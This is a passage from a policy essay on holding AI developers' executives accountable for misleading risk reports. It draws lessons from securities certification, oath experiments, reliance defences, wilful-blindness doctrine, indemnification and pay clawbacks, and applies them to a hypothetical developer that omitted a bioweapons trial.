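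The interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and assurance. Sheedy notes in *Risk Governance* that 18 of the 41 were accountable under the regime. They knew how their banks handled risk, but they also had a reason to approve of the new rules, which gave people in their jobs more influence. The researchers had no measurements from before the regime and no unregulated banks for comparison.

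One advantage of the Australian study over the British one is that it proposes a mechanism psychologists have tested. People who expect to justify a decision tend to look for more information and prepare for counter-arguments. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that people think more carefully only if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants tend to supply it, and those who have already decided defend their decision.

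These conditions are useful for designing a certificate. If Northgate's chief executive first hears about the certificate when the report is finished, she will probably look for reasons to sign it. If she knows before the trials begin that an expert regulator will question her about them, she is more likely to ask what could go wrong.

Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* reports that by February 2021, more than two years after the Australian regime began, the authorities had not yet brought an enforcement case under it. If executives did become more careful, clearly assigned responsibility and the threat of a penalty were enough to make them so, at least for a while.

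### Whether signing an oath makes people honest

*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), a famous paper, seemed to show that even the position of a signature affects honesty. It reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had a reason to understate how far they drove. Customers who signed an honesty statement at the top of the form supposedly reported driving about 10% more than those who signed at the bottom. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

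The same researchers and two others later tried to repeat the result (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran five variations with 4,559 people and directly repeated one laboratory experiment with 1,235. Signing first made no difference. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The reported mileages, for example, were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that, a pattern real driving does not produce. The journal retracted the paper the next month.

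The retraction removes the case for putting the signature at the top of a form. It doesn't show that signatures are useless, because the research mainly compared early signatures with late ones, though the first laboratory experiment also had a group that signed nothing.

In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of whether taking an oath makes people more honest. In an online game, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money and could keep more of it by underreporting their income for tax. Some took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths that experts had selected. Ten of the oaths increased honest reporting by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and the experts were poor at predicting which would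 work.

This is good evidence that the right wording can reduce small lies among strangers who face no punishment. An executive deciding about a billion-dollar release has far more to gain, and her lawyers can help her find a reading of the oath that lets her sign. She may also sign so many documents that she gives little thought to one more. A legislature could still test several wordings before choosing one, since experts' guesses are evidently unreliable.

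### How far the results carry over to AI risk reports

| Finding | How well it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn accounts had little or no effect on most share prices | Poorly | Investors price profits, while the harm from a model would fall mostly on other people |
| Managers manipulated accounts less and business decisions more | The direction is plausible, but not the size | Developers can choose weaker tests, but other reforms may explain the fall |
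| Executives lost jobs and wealth when caught | Partly | Much of the loss came from falling share prices, and AI omissions are harder to detect |
| Finance chiefs with weak controls lost pay and jobs | Fairly well | Developers' boards could judge controls over testing in the same way |
| Bank managers said they took more care | Fairly well for diligence, poorly for accuracy | The psychology is general, but nobody checked whether the banks' risk estimates improved |
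| Some oaths reduced lying in a game | Poorly | The stakes were tiny and the people were not executives |

Most of the accounting research depends on finding out later which accounts were wrong. A restatement gives researchers a date, an amount and the names of the people who signed. Developers' risk reports have no equivalent. Anthropic came close to a restatement when it downgraded its February verdict on known weapons, but it did so voluntarily, and no rule defined what counted as an error. Researchers could not build a dataset from a few such admissions.

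There are also very few developers, which would make the effect of a certification law hard to detect. Suppose ten developers each publish two reports a year, and inspectors find a serious omission in 30% of the reports. If a law halved that rate, researchers would need about 120 reports from before the law and 120 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. That would take six years on each side of the law, during which the models, the tests and probably the developers would change. The calculation also treats every report as independent, although a company that hides one result is more likely to hide the next. Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause even with 87,217 company-years of data.

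Counting catastrophes cannot show whether a certification law works, because the law could make reports much more honest without visibly changing the number of disasters. Counting omissions is more practical, but a new law usually brings new inspectors, who find omissions that would previously have gone unnoticed. Financial restatements by American companies rose for several years after 2002, partly because companies and auditors were looking harder. If known omissions in AI risk reports doubled after a certification law, the count alone would not show whether the law had failed or worked.

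## How officers protect themselves with advisers, caveats and insurance

A chief executive who has to certify a risk report will take precautions before she signs. She can collect signatures from her staff, ask lawyers and outside evaluators for reassurance, soften the wording, avoid learning certain things, and arrange for the company or an insurer to pay if she gets into trouble. Most of these precautions have a legitimate use, and some make the report more accurate. But they can also leave her with a true statement from which readers learn very little.

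### Signatures from subordinates

With sub-certification, employees sign statements about their own areas, and the certifying officer relies on those statements when she signs for the whole company. Sarbanes-Oxley requires certificates only from the chief executive and the chief financial officer. But Compliance Week, a trade publication, reports that many companies also collect them from lower-level employees, partly to let the top officers "breathe a little easier".

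Northgate's chief executive cannot watch every trial, and a head of testing who has to sign for the results will probably check them more carefully. The law firm BCLP advises companies to tailor each statement to the signer's role instead of repeating the main certificate. The head of testing can vouch for a list of trials, but she may not know whether the rest of the report is misleading.

The trouble is that each person summarises what the person below wrote. At Northgate, the third trial might travel up like this:

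| Signer | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scientist who ran the trial | "With the model, 11 of 20 novices finished the task. With a search engine, 4 of 20 did. Two of the 11 have laboratory training." |
| Head of testing | "One trial in three suggested an effect, but our screening of participants failed." |
| Head of safety | "Two trials found no effect. One run excluded on quality grounds." |
| General counsel | "All evaluations that met our quality standards support the rating." |
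| Chief executive | "To my knowledge, this report is accurate." |

Each signer could defend her own sentence, but the figures were left out at the first handover. If the team had excluded only the two trained participants, the count would have been 9 of 18 people finishing with the model and 4 of 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. The result is inconclusive, but it is a good reason to repeat the trial, and the chief executive cannot tell that from her summary.

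If each of the four handovers had an independent 80% chance of passing on a warning clearly, the chief executive would receive it 41% of the time. Adding a direct route to her from the scientist, even one that worked half the time, would raise this to about 70%.

FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, warns that sub-certification may shift responsibility to someone else or leave it unclear who is responsible. The signatures may also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. In *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) ran an experiment about employees who know that a superior has committed fraud. If the superior had signed a sub-certificate, participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud and less inclined to report it. The experiment measured intentions rather than real reports, but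 it suggests that Northgate's scientist might keep quiet once the head of safety has signed.

A law could allow sub-certificates but require that each one give results in figures and that the chief executive receive the originals along with any summary. In 2002 the SEC recommended that companies create a committee to decide what is material and report to the senior officers. An AI developer's committee should include someone who worked on the tests.

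### Reliance on lawyers and experts

An officer accused of wilfully breaking the law can argue that she followed her lawyer's advice. American courts generally accept this defence only if she sought the advice in good faith before acting, told the lawyer every important fact, received advice that the conduct was lawful, and then followed it. It works because an officer who honestly relied on her lawyer's advice did not mean to break the law.

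If Northgate's chief executive told her lawyer only that one run had failed a quality check, she could not use the lawyer's advice as a defence, because the lawyer never learned the run's result. The advice also has to be about law, so it can cover whether she must disclose an excluded trial but not whether the biologists were right to exclude it. If she relies on the advice in court, she normally has to show prosecutors her correspondence with the lawyer on the subject.

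Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has a wider rule for directors. Section 141(e) of its corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts. To be protected when relying on an expert, a director must reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

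Delaware's Supreme Court limited this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing firm, had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not studied the sale agreement. The court said the law allowed "good faith, not blind, reliance" and ruled against the directors.

The rule would give a certifying officer limited protection. It covers directors and members of board committees, not officers acting in that role. It also applies only to duties owed to the company and its shareholders, so it would not excuse a false certificate under an AI law unless the legislature said so.

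### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

The fine on Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, shows that relying on others can fail to protect an officer even when nobody has lied. TSB was moving its customers from Lloyds' computer systems to a new platform built by SABIS, the IT arm of its Spanish parent, Sabadell. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers.

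According to the PRA, SABIS wrote to Abarca on 5 April 2018 to confirm that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". Three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed they were ready, and it expected the fourth to do so. Nearly all of these confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memorandum recommending the move was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. TSB moved its customers that weekend and had practically no way to reverse the move. The failures that followed affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them.

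The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on a letter that was partly a statement of expectations. He knew that tests were outstanding, but he did not ask for an updated confirmation or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. He also failed to have TSB formally reassess SABIS after services already moved to the new platform had problems. The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30% because he settled, leaving £81,620. The Bank of England notes that TSB had paid £48.65 million.

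The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. Under a law that punished only knowing falsehoods, he would probably have faced no penalty. The PRA could hold him responsible because the British rule required him to take reasonable steps, and the PRA did not accept that a supplier's contract or letter was enough.

### Outside evaluators and internal audit

An AI executive may be tempted to use an evaluator's report the way Abarca used SABIS's letter. An outside review can be very valuable to her. An officer should want to know about criticism like METR's of Anthropic's February report before she signs. But "METR reviewed this section" can describe very different amounts of work.

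METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence for its later review of the same section, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. For the August section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". In an earlier review of OpenAI's tests on an open-weight model, METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement, followed guidelines that OpenAI had set, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR made 17 recommendations, but the review was too narrow for an officer to fairly present it as support for a whole risk report.

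Developers have since offered more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, so they should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, although the company can still require some redactions.

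OpenAI's embedded assessment programme began in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations and covers how OpenAI will handle scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The projects are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert their own training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

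Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

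A narrow pilot is better than none, but it becomes a problem when an officer cites it for something the evaluators never examined. If Transluce found OpenAI's alignment tests sound, that finding would give an OpenAI executive no evidence about the company's bioweapon filters.

Internal auditors could cover some of the gaps, because they can look at the whole company all year. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors check three things: how a model behaves, whether the systems around it work, and whether managers follow the company's rules for releases and warnings. Of the three, findings about the model go out of date fastest. An audit of the surrounding systems might have caught the gap in Anthropic's filters.

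The auditors should report to the board, not to the executives they audit. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists, but they acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Northgate's board should therefore appoint the chief audit executive and decide whether she keeps the job.

A company should not choose all of its outside reviewers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that government examiners inspect every large developer. If enough qualified private reviewers emerged, each developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second. A reviewer the government assigns has less reason to worry about losing the next contract over an unwelcome finding.

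### Knowledge qualifiers, scope limits and cautions

An officer can also protect herself by qualifying the certificate she signs. Adding "to my knowledge" is fair when she cannot check everything herself. It is also fair to certify the report only as of a stated date, because models and safeguards change. But if every signer in a chain adds "to my knowledge", the chief executive's final certificate can be true simply because nobody told her about any problems.

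A 1995 US securities law gives extra protection to listed companies' forecasts. Investors generally cannot win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. The company also has a defence if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. This safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, not to SEC cases, and excludes initial public offerings.

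Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts so that companies could publish them without fearing a lawsuit each time one failed. Forecasts by AI developers are also useful, particularly those about what their next model might do. But the safe harbour does not cover statements of present fact, such as "our filters screen every conversation", and a caution may not protect a company if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 1996 a federal judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

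Northgate's lawyers could make a plain statement almost impossible to disprove in a few steps:

| Version | What would show that it is false | What readers no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| "The model does not help novices make known biological agents." | A sound trial in which it helped them | Nothing yet |
| "We believe the model does not significantly help novices make them." | Proof that the company doubted this or based it on a false fact | Whether the model helps a little |
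| "Based on the evaluations we consider reliable, we believe the model does not significantly help." | Proof that the company considered a contrary trial reliable | Whether there was a contrary trial |
| "To our knowledge, the evaluations we consider reliable did not indicate significant help from the version tested in June." | Proof that the signer knew of a reliable trial of that version that showed significant help | Whether customers now use a different version |
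| "Evaluations have inherent limits, and actual risk may differ materially. To our knowledge, those we consider reliable did not indicate significant help from the version tested in June." | The same proof | Whether the company thinks the model is dangerous |

A developer that had run ten clean trials could publish the last version word for word, and so could a developer that had thrown out a bad trial. Under *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court's case on misleading opinions, someone might still be able to argue that the statement misled by omission, but only after finding out about the discarded trial.

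Some caveats make a report more informative. A scientist can use "two of the 20 participants had laboratory training" to interpret the result, but "evaluations have inherent limits" could appear in any report. A law should require reports to state the plain finding and its figures first, and to give the specific fact behind each caveat. If a company limits a statement to an earlier date or version, the law should also require it to list any important changes since then.

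### Delegation, privilege and wilful blindness

An officer who never learns of a problem has an even simpler defence. No chief executive can run every test, so she has to delegate, but she can do it in a way that keeps bad news from reaching her. She can also ask for sensitive advice only in person, or send a worrying result through the lawyers so that the company can call it confidential.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), delegation did not protect John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He argued that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but they had already failed to fix similar problems in Philadelphia. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did neither. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent. He was fined a total of $250, and prison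 would be much harder to justify on the same basis.

Where the law requires knowledge, prosecutors can use the doctrine of wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

Global-Tech's subsidiary had bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He found no problem and wrote a letter approving the design. The Court held that the subsidiary had blinded itself to the patent by hiding the copying from its lawyer.

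Northgate's chief executive would be in similar trouble if she strongly suspected that the excluded run was bad and told her staff not to show her its results. If she merely read the summary and asked nothing further, she would probably not meet the test. A duty of inquiry would cover this gap by making failure to ask a breach in itself.

Legal privilege lets people speak frankly to their lawyers, which helps an officer find out what the law requires. In the United States it protects those communications but not the underlying facts, so Northgate could not hide the third trial by emailing the results to its general counsel. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank had commissioned the report through its lawyers, but the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report for business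 reasons anyway.

An AI law could avoid such disputes by declaring that test results, incident logs and risk estimates are ordinary business records, even if a lawyer requested them. For unwritten advice, it could require the officer to briefly record whom she asked about each danger and what they answered. She and a subordinate could still agree to write a misleading note, but both would then have falsified a record.

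### Who pays the officer's fines and legal costs

Even if an officer loses her case, her company may pay. Delaware allows a company to cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and fines in cases brought by outsiders if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was not acting against the company's interests. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. A conviction does not by itself prove that she failed to meet these standards. If she is still an officer, directors who are not involved in the case can decide whether she met them, and they may be generous to their own chief executive.

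Directors' and officers' insurance pays when the company cannot or will not. Delaware lets companies buy it even for liabilities they could not cover themselves. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final court judgment. An officer who settles may therefore keep her cover, although the SEC normally makes those who settle with it promise not to have the company or an insurer pay their penalties.

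A good argument for paying defence costs is that a wrongly accused officer could face years of legal bills, and without help only very rich people could safely take the job. But a fine does not deter an officer if the company pays it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids firms to pay penalties it has imposed on current or former employees, and it forbids insurance against those penalties. Barclays, for example, could not have paid Jes Staley's £1.1 million fine. Firms may still pay for an employee's legal defence.

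Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' cover. It would exclude claims arising from a company's use, deployment or development of AI, which for a frontier developer could mean nearly every claim. Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, not to directors' and officers' cover.

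An insurance exclusion would make little difference to an officer whose company could still pay. It would matter most if a disaster bankrupted the developer, because neither the company nor an insurer would then cover her. But honest officers would also have no one to pay for their defence, so legislators should not rely on insurers to create the right incentives. A better rule would ban the company and its insurers from paying penalties for knowingly or recklessly false certificates, as SEC rules already ban companies from reimbursing executives for clawed-back pay. They could still advance defence costs, which an officer would have to repay if convicted.

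### Rules that would keep the signature meaningful

A duty of inquiry like the one in the model certificate is the most useful protection against an empty certificate. The officer should also have to follow up on any answer that would puzzle a reasonable person, such as "one run excluded on quality grounds".

People who disagree with the report should be able to attach objections in their own words. Northgate's scientist could write up to two pages, which the company could redact only for security or trade secrets, and the regulator would receive the full text. The company would have to add a reply next to the objection explaining why it did not change the rating. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's August report conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. A written reply would at least show readers the company's reasoning. The page limit would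 discourage staff from filling the report with minor disputes.

If an officer cites an outside evaluator, the report should state who chose the scope, how long the work took, which models and records the evaluators saw, whom they could interview, and what the company refused or redacted. Some evaluators have already negotiated some of these disclosures. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration included a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. For an earlier report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and publicly assessed Anthropic's reasons for its redactions. A law could require these disclosures so that evaluators would not have to bargain for them.

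Employees still need a whistleblower channel when a company has embedded evaluators. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with evidence against her managers needs a way to reach the regulator without the company's knowledge. The law should protect her from retaliation, override any confidentiality agreement that would stop her, and make clear that her boss's signature does not excuse her from reporting a known falsehood. Under the ARI blueprint, a whistleblower's report could prompt a special examination of the company.

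An officer who discovers a mistake needs a reason to correct it. If a correction mainly gives prosecutors evidence against her, she may stay silent and hope no one notices the mistake. The federal law on false testimony in court offers one model. A witness who admits to a lie during the same proceeding can escape prosecution under that law, but most courts require her to admit it before the lie has substantially affected the case and before it becomes clear that others will expose it.

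A similar rule for AI could protect an officer who corrected a report within the five working days that the model certificate allows, provided that no investigator, journalist or whistleblower was already about to reveal the error. The protection should not cover an officer who knew about the error when she signed, to stop companies from signing carelessly and correcting the report later.

The correction should also be easy to find. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, describes the company's revised verdict on known weapons as a "quiet retroactive downgrade". When METR revised its review of the February report, it published both versions with an appendix on the differences. A developer could do the same and put the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change on the first page.

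## Taking back executives' pay after a misleading risk report

If Northgate understates a risk and releases its model on time, its executives may collect bonuses and sell shares long before anyone finds out. A clawback recovers pay they have already received, and malus cancels pay they are still waiting for. To fine an executive, a regulator has to prove that she broke a rule. A clawback can rest on the argument that the company paid her based on wrong information, so it may not require proof of guilt, and it can reach people who never signed the report.

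Losing pay can also cost an executive far more than a fine. Barclays cancelled about £17.8 million of Jes Staley's bonuses and share awards, about sixteen times the fine the Upper Tribunal set.

### When American companies must recover pay

Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley (*Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits* in the U.S. Code) applies when misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. They must also hand over any profit they made from selling the company's shares during those 12 months.

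The statute does not specify whose misconduct counts. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the SEC sued the chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a California water treatment company that had corrected its accounts. A trial judge cleared both men, but a federal appeals court set that judgment aside and held that the SEC could recover an officer's pay even if the misconduct was entirely someone else's. Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts chain CSK Auto, had already returned $2.8 million in 2011, although the SEC never accused him of taking part in the company's fraud.

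Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC put the act's clawback provision into effect in 2022 with rule 10D-1, which makes stock exchanges require every listed company to adopt and follow a recovery policy. The policy must apply after any correction of a material accounting error, even an honest one. In the Federal Register, the SEC said Congress designed the provision to return money that belongs to the company and its shareholders, "not to punish wrongdoing". The SEC refused to limit recovery to officers involved in the error, because companies would then spend time and money arguing over who had caused it.

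The rule covers current and former executive officers, including the president, the finance chief, the heads of major divisions and anyone else who makes policy for the company. The rule, as reproduced by PwC, applies only to pay the officer received while the company was listed and in the three completed financial years before it had to correct its accounts.

An executive repays only the difference between what she received and what she would have received under the corrected accounts, according to WTW's *SEC adopts final clawback rules on incentive based executive compensation* (2022). If she earned $3 million for meeting a profit target but would have earned $1 million based on the true profit, she owes $2 million. Awards that depend on the share price are also covered, according to Orrick's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* (2022), but WTW notes that shares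 that vest only because she stayed at the company are not.

The SEC also anticipated that a board might delay admitting an error until the best-paid years fell outside the three-year period. The period therefore runs back from the date the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that it had to correct the accounts. If a court or regulator orders a correction before then, the period runs back from the date of the order.

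The Justice Department tried a different approach in a three-year pilot that began in March 2023. A company settling a criminal case with the department's Criminal Division could reduce its fine by a dollar for every dollar it recovered from employees involved in the wrongdoing, or from supervisors who knew of it or deliberately ignored it. The company also kept the money it recovered. If it tried in good faith and failed, prosecutors could still reduce its fine by up to a quarter of the amount it had sought. Each settlement required the company to make compliance a factor in its bonus system.

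In an early example, prosecutors in a bribery case reduced the chemical company Albemarle's fine by $763,453, the amount it had withheld in bonuses from employees suspected of wrongdoing. The incentive is sensible, but the reduction was tiny compared with the more than $218 million that Albemarle paid to settle.

### What British banks can cancel or recover

British banks have to hold back part of a senior banker's bonus for years, so they can cancel it if problems come to light. They can reduce or recover pay without an accounting correction if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or if the business suffers a material failure of risk management.

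The regulators relaxed the timetable in October 2025. Higher-paid senior managers had faced the longest minimum deferral, seven years, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The Bank's *PS21/25* (2025) reduced the minimum to four years for everyone covered and allowed part of the award to vest each year. A bank must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, so it holds back £468,000 of a £1 million bonus.

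The regulators chose four years partly because their analysis found that 70% of bad outcomes from risk-taking came to light within that time, but fewer than half within three years. For outcomes that take longer to emerge, they expect a bank to freeze all of a person's unpaid awards during an investigation that could affect those awards, which matters in a slow case like Staley's.

A bank can claw back pay after a banker has received it. Stephenson Harwood's *Bankers' bonuses* gives the recovery period as five years, or seven for senior managers. A&O Shearman's *UK bankers' remuneration reform* notes that the period has become shorter for some other bankers. According to Mondaq's *UK bankers' remuneration reform*, the regulators had proposed that, in return for earlier payment, banks cut pay more rigorously after failures that happened "on their watch".

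| Rule | Trigger | People covered | Pay covered | Period | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | Accounting correction caused by misconduct | Chief executive and finance chief | Bonuses, share awards and profits from share sales | 12 months after the faulty accounts came out | Misconduct by someone, not necessarily the officer |
| Rule 10D-1 | Correction of a material accounting error | Current and former executive officers | Excess pay that depended on a financial measure | Three completed financial years before the correction was due | None |
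| UK bank rules | Misbehaviour, material error or failure of risk management | Senior managers and other staff who can expose the bank to serious risk | Bonuses and share awards | At least four years' deferral; clawback for five years, or seven for senior managers | Personal error or responsibility for the failure |
| Justice Department pilot | Company settles a criminal case | Wrongdoers, and supervisors who knew or looked away | Whatever the company's policy covers | Set by the company | Yes |

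### Why a misleading risk report would not trigger any of them

Suppose Northgate is listed in New York and admits that it left out the third bioweapons trial. Its revenue and profit figures are still correct, so it has no accounts to restate, and neither section 304 nor rule 10D-1 applies. The British rules would cover what Northgate did if it were a bank, but it isn't one. The Justice Department's pilot would have needed a criminal case against the company.

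The American rules could apply indirectly. If Northgate had hidden a safety failure that obliged it to compensate customers, and had left that cost out of its accounts, it might have to correct them. But this would depend on how much it owed customers rather than on the danger to the public.

The SEC may also weaken its existing rules. Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026) reports that several panelists complained about mandatory clawbacks at an SEC meeting on executive pay. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists clawbacks among the requirements that participants thought the SEC should reconsider. In August the SEC sent a proposal on pay disclosure to the White House for review. The SEC could narrow rule 10D-1, but Dodd-Frank requires it to have some kind of clawback rule, so only Congress could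 abolish the requirement. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) still treated the rule as fully in force in March.

A separate SEC proposal from May would let most listed companies disclose less about what they pay their executives. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* estimates that 81% of them would qualify. The proposal would not change disclosure by the largest established companies, though the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026) expects the SEC to change their rules later. Anthropic might qualify at first despite its size, because newly listed companies start in the category with the lightest duties. Outsiders would then find it harder to see whether its executives had lost any pay after a misleading report.

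### How AI developers pay their executives

Anthropic's executives earn most of their money from shares that vest if they stay. Dario Amodei was paid $18 million for 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.4 million, mostly in shares and options (Reuters, *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, KSL). Each received much larger awards in 2026, which Gerut (2026) values at about $505 million per person if the company is worth $2 trillion (*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). The restricted shares in these awards vest quarterly over several years after Anthropic goes public, provided the two stay at the company.

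Neither condition is a financial measure, so rule 10D-1 would probably not cover these shares even if Anthropic had to correct its accounts. Section 304 could, because it includes every kind of share-based pay. But it applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer, so it would not cover Daniela Amodei, the president.

The co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy may be outside both rules. Gerut reports that Anthropic counts only two of its seven founders, the Amodeis, as executive officers, although all seven receive equal pay. A law on risk reports should therefore name the jobs it covers instead of relying on the list in securities law.

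Elon Musk's main awards at SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, depend on the company's market value, along with a colony on Mars and data centres in space. An accounting correction could plausibly affect those awards because share price counts as a financial measure.

At the other extreme, Sam Altman confirmed in an interview that he holds no direct shares in OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He now thinks it was a mistake not to take shares. He has only a tiny indirect interest through an old investment, so a clawback would recover almost nothing from him.

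Gerut and Reuters, in their accounts of Anthropic's pay, mention no safety targets and no clawback for misreporting a safety risk. As a listed company, Anthropic needs a recovery policy for accounting errors, and it could voluntarily extend that policy to misleading risk reports. The closest example among large developers is Microsoft, which, after serious breaches, began in 2024 to base part of its senior leaders' bonuses on cybersecurity. That rewards better security, but it doesn't by itself take money back from leaders who misdescribe a model's dangers.

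Anthropic's board is better placed than most to take back founders' pay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors, though the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters. If a founder chooses a company's whole board, a regulator would need its own power to recover the pay.

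### A trigger for AI risk reports

An AI clawback needs a trigger to replace the accounting correction. The best candidate is a material correction to a risk report. A correction is material if it fixes a false statement or omission that existed when the officer signed, and if the correct information would have raised a rating, required another safeguard or delayed a release. A rating that rises because scientists have learned something new should not count.

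A company could avoid that trigger by never publishing a correction. The law should therefore copy the SEC's test and also start the process on the date the board reasonably should have concluded that a correction was necessary. A finding by a regulator or court that the report was materially misleading should also start the process.

The clawback should apply to the certifying officer, the other senior executives who could have held back the release, and the heads of safety and testing, even if they have since left. It should cover bonuses, all share awards, including those that vest with time alone, and profits from any other shares these people sold while the report was misleading. A seven-year limit, like the one for British senior managers, would leave time for problems that are slow to come to light.

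The amount is harder to settle, because no one can recalculate a share price as if the company had reported the missing trial. The simplest answer is to tie the amount to fault:

- An officer who knew the report was misleading loses everything that vested, or was still due to vest, from the award she held when she signed.
- An officer who should have known loses half.
- An officer who made reasonable inquiries loses only an estimate of what she gained by selling at an inflated price.

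Innocent officers should owe nothing if the company publishes the correction within five working days of learning of the error, the deadline in the model certificate. For example, when Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in August, the correction would have been a trigger for taking back pay, because the gap in its bioweapon filters predated the February report. It would be perverse to take the authors' pay because the company had disclosed a gap they may not have known about, unless Anthropic had delayed the disclosure after discovering the gap.

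### What Northgate could recover

Suppose Northgate gives its chief executive 400,000 shares in January 2027, and 100,000 vest at the end of each of the next four years. In February 2027 she certifies the report, which omits the third trial, although she has read the trial's results. The release goes ahead, and the shares trade at $150 from then until the omission becomes public. If she had reported the trial, Northgate would have delayed the release and the shares would have been worth $100.

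If no one ever finds out, her award is worth $60 million instead of $40 million, so she gains $20 million by lying. Suppose she sells 60% of each batch as soon as it vests. When the company corrects the report, the share price falls to $100.

Now suppose Northgate had also locked up 60% of each batch for four years after it vested, so that she could sell only the other 40%. The comparison depends on when the correction comes:

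| Correction published | Pay arrangement | Shares Northgate can cancel | Cash and shares it must get back from her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
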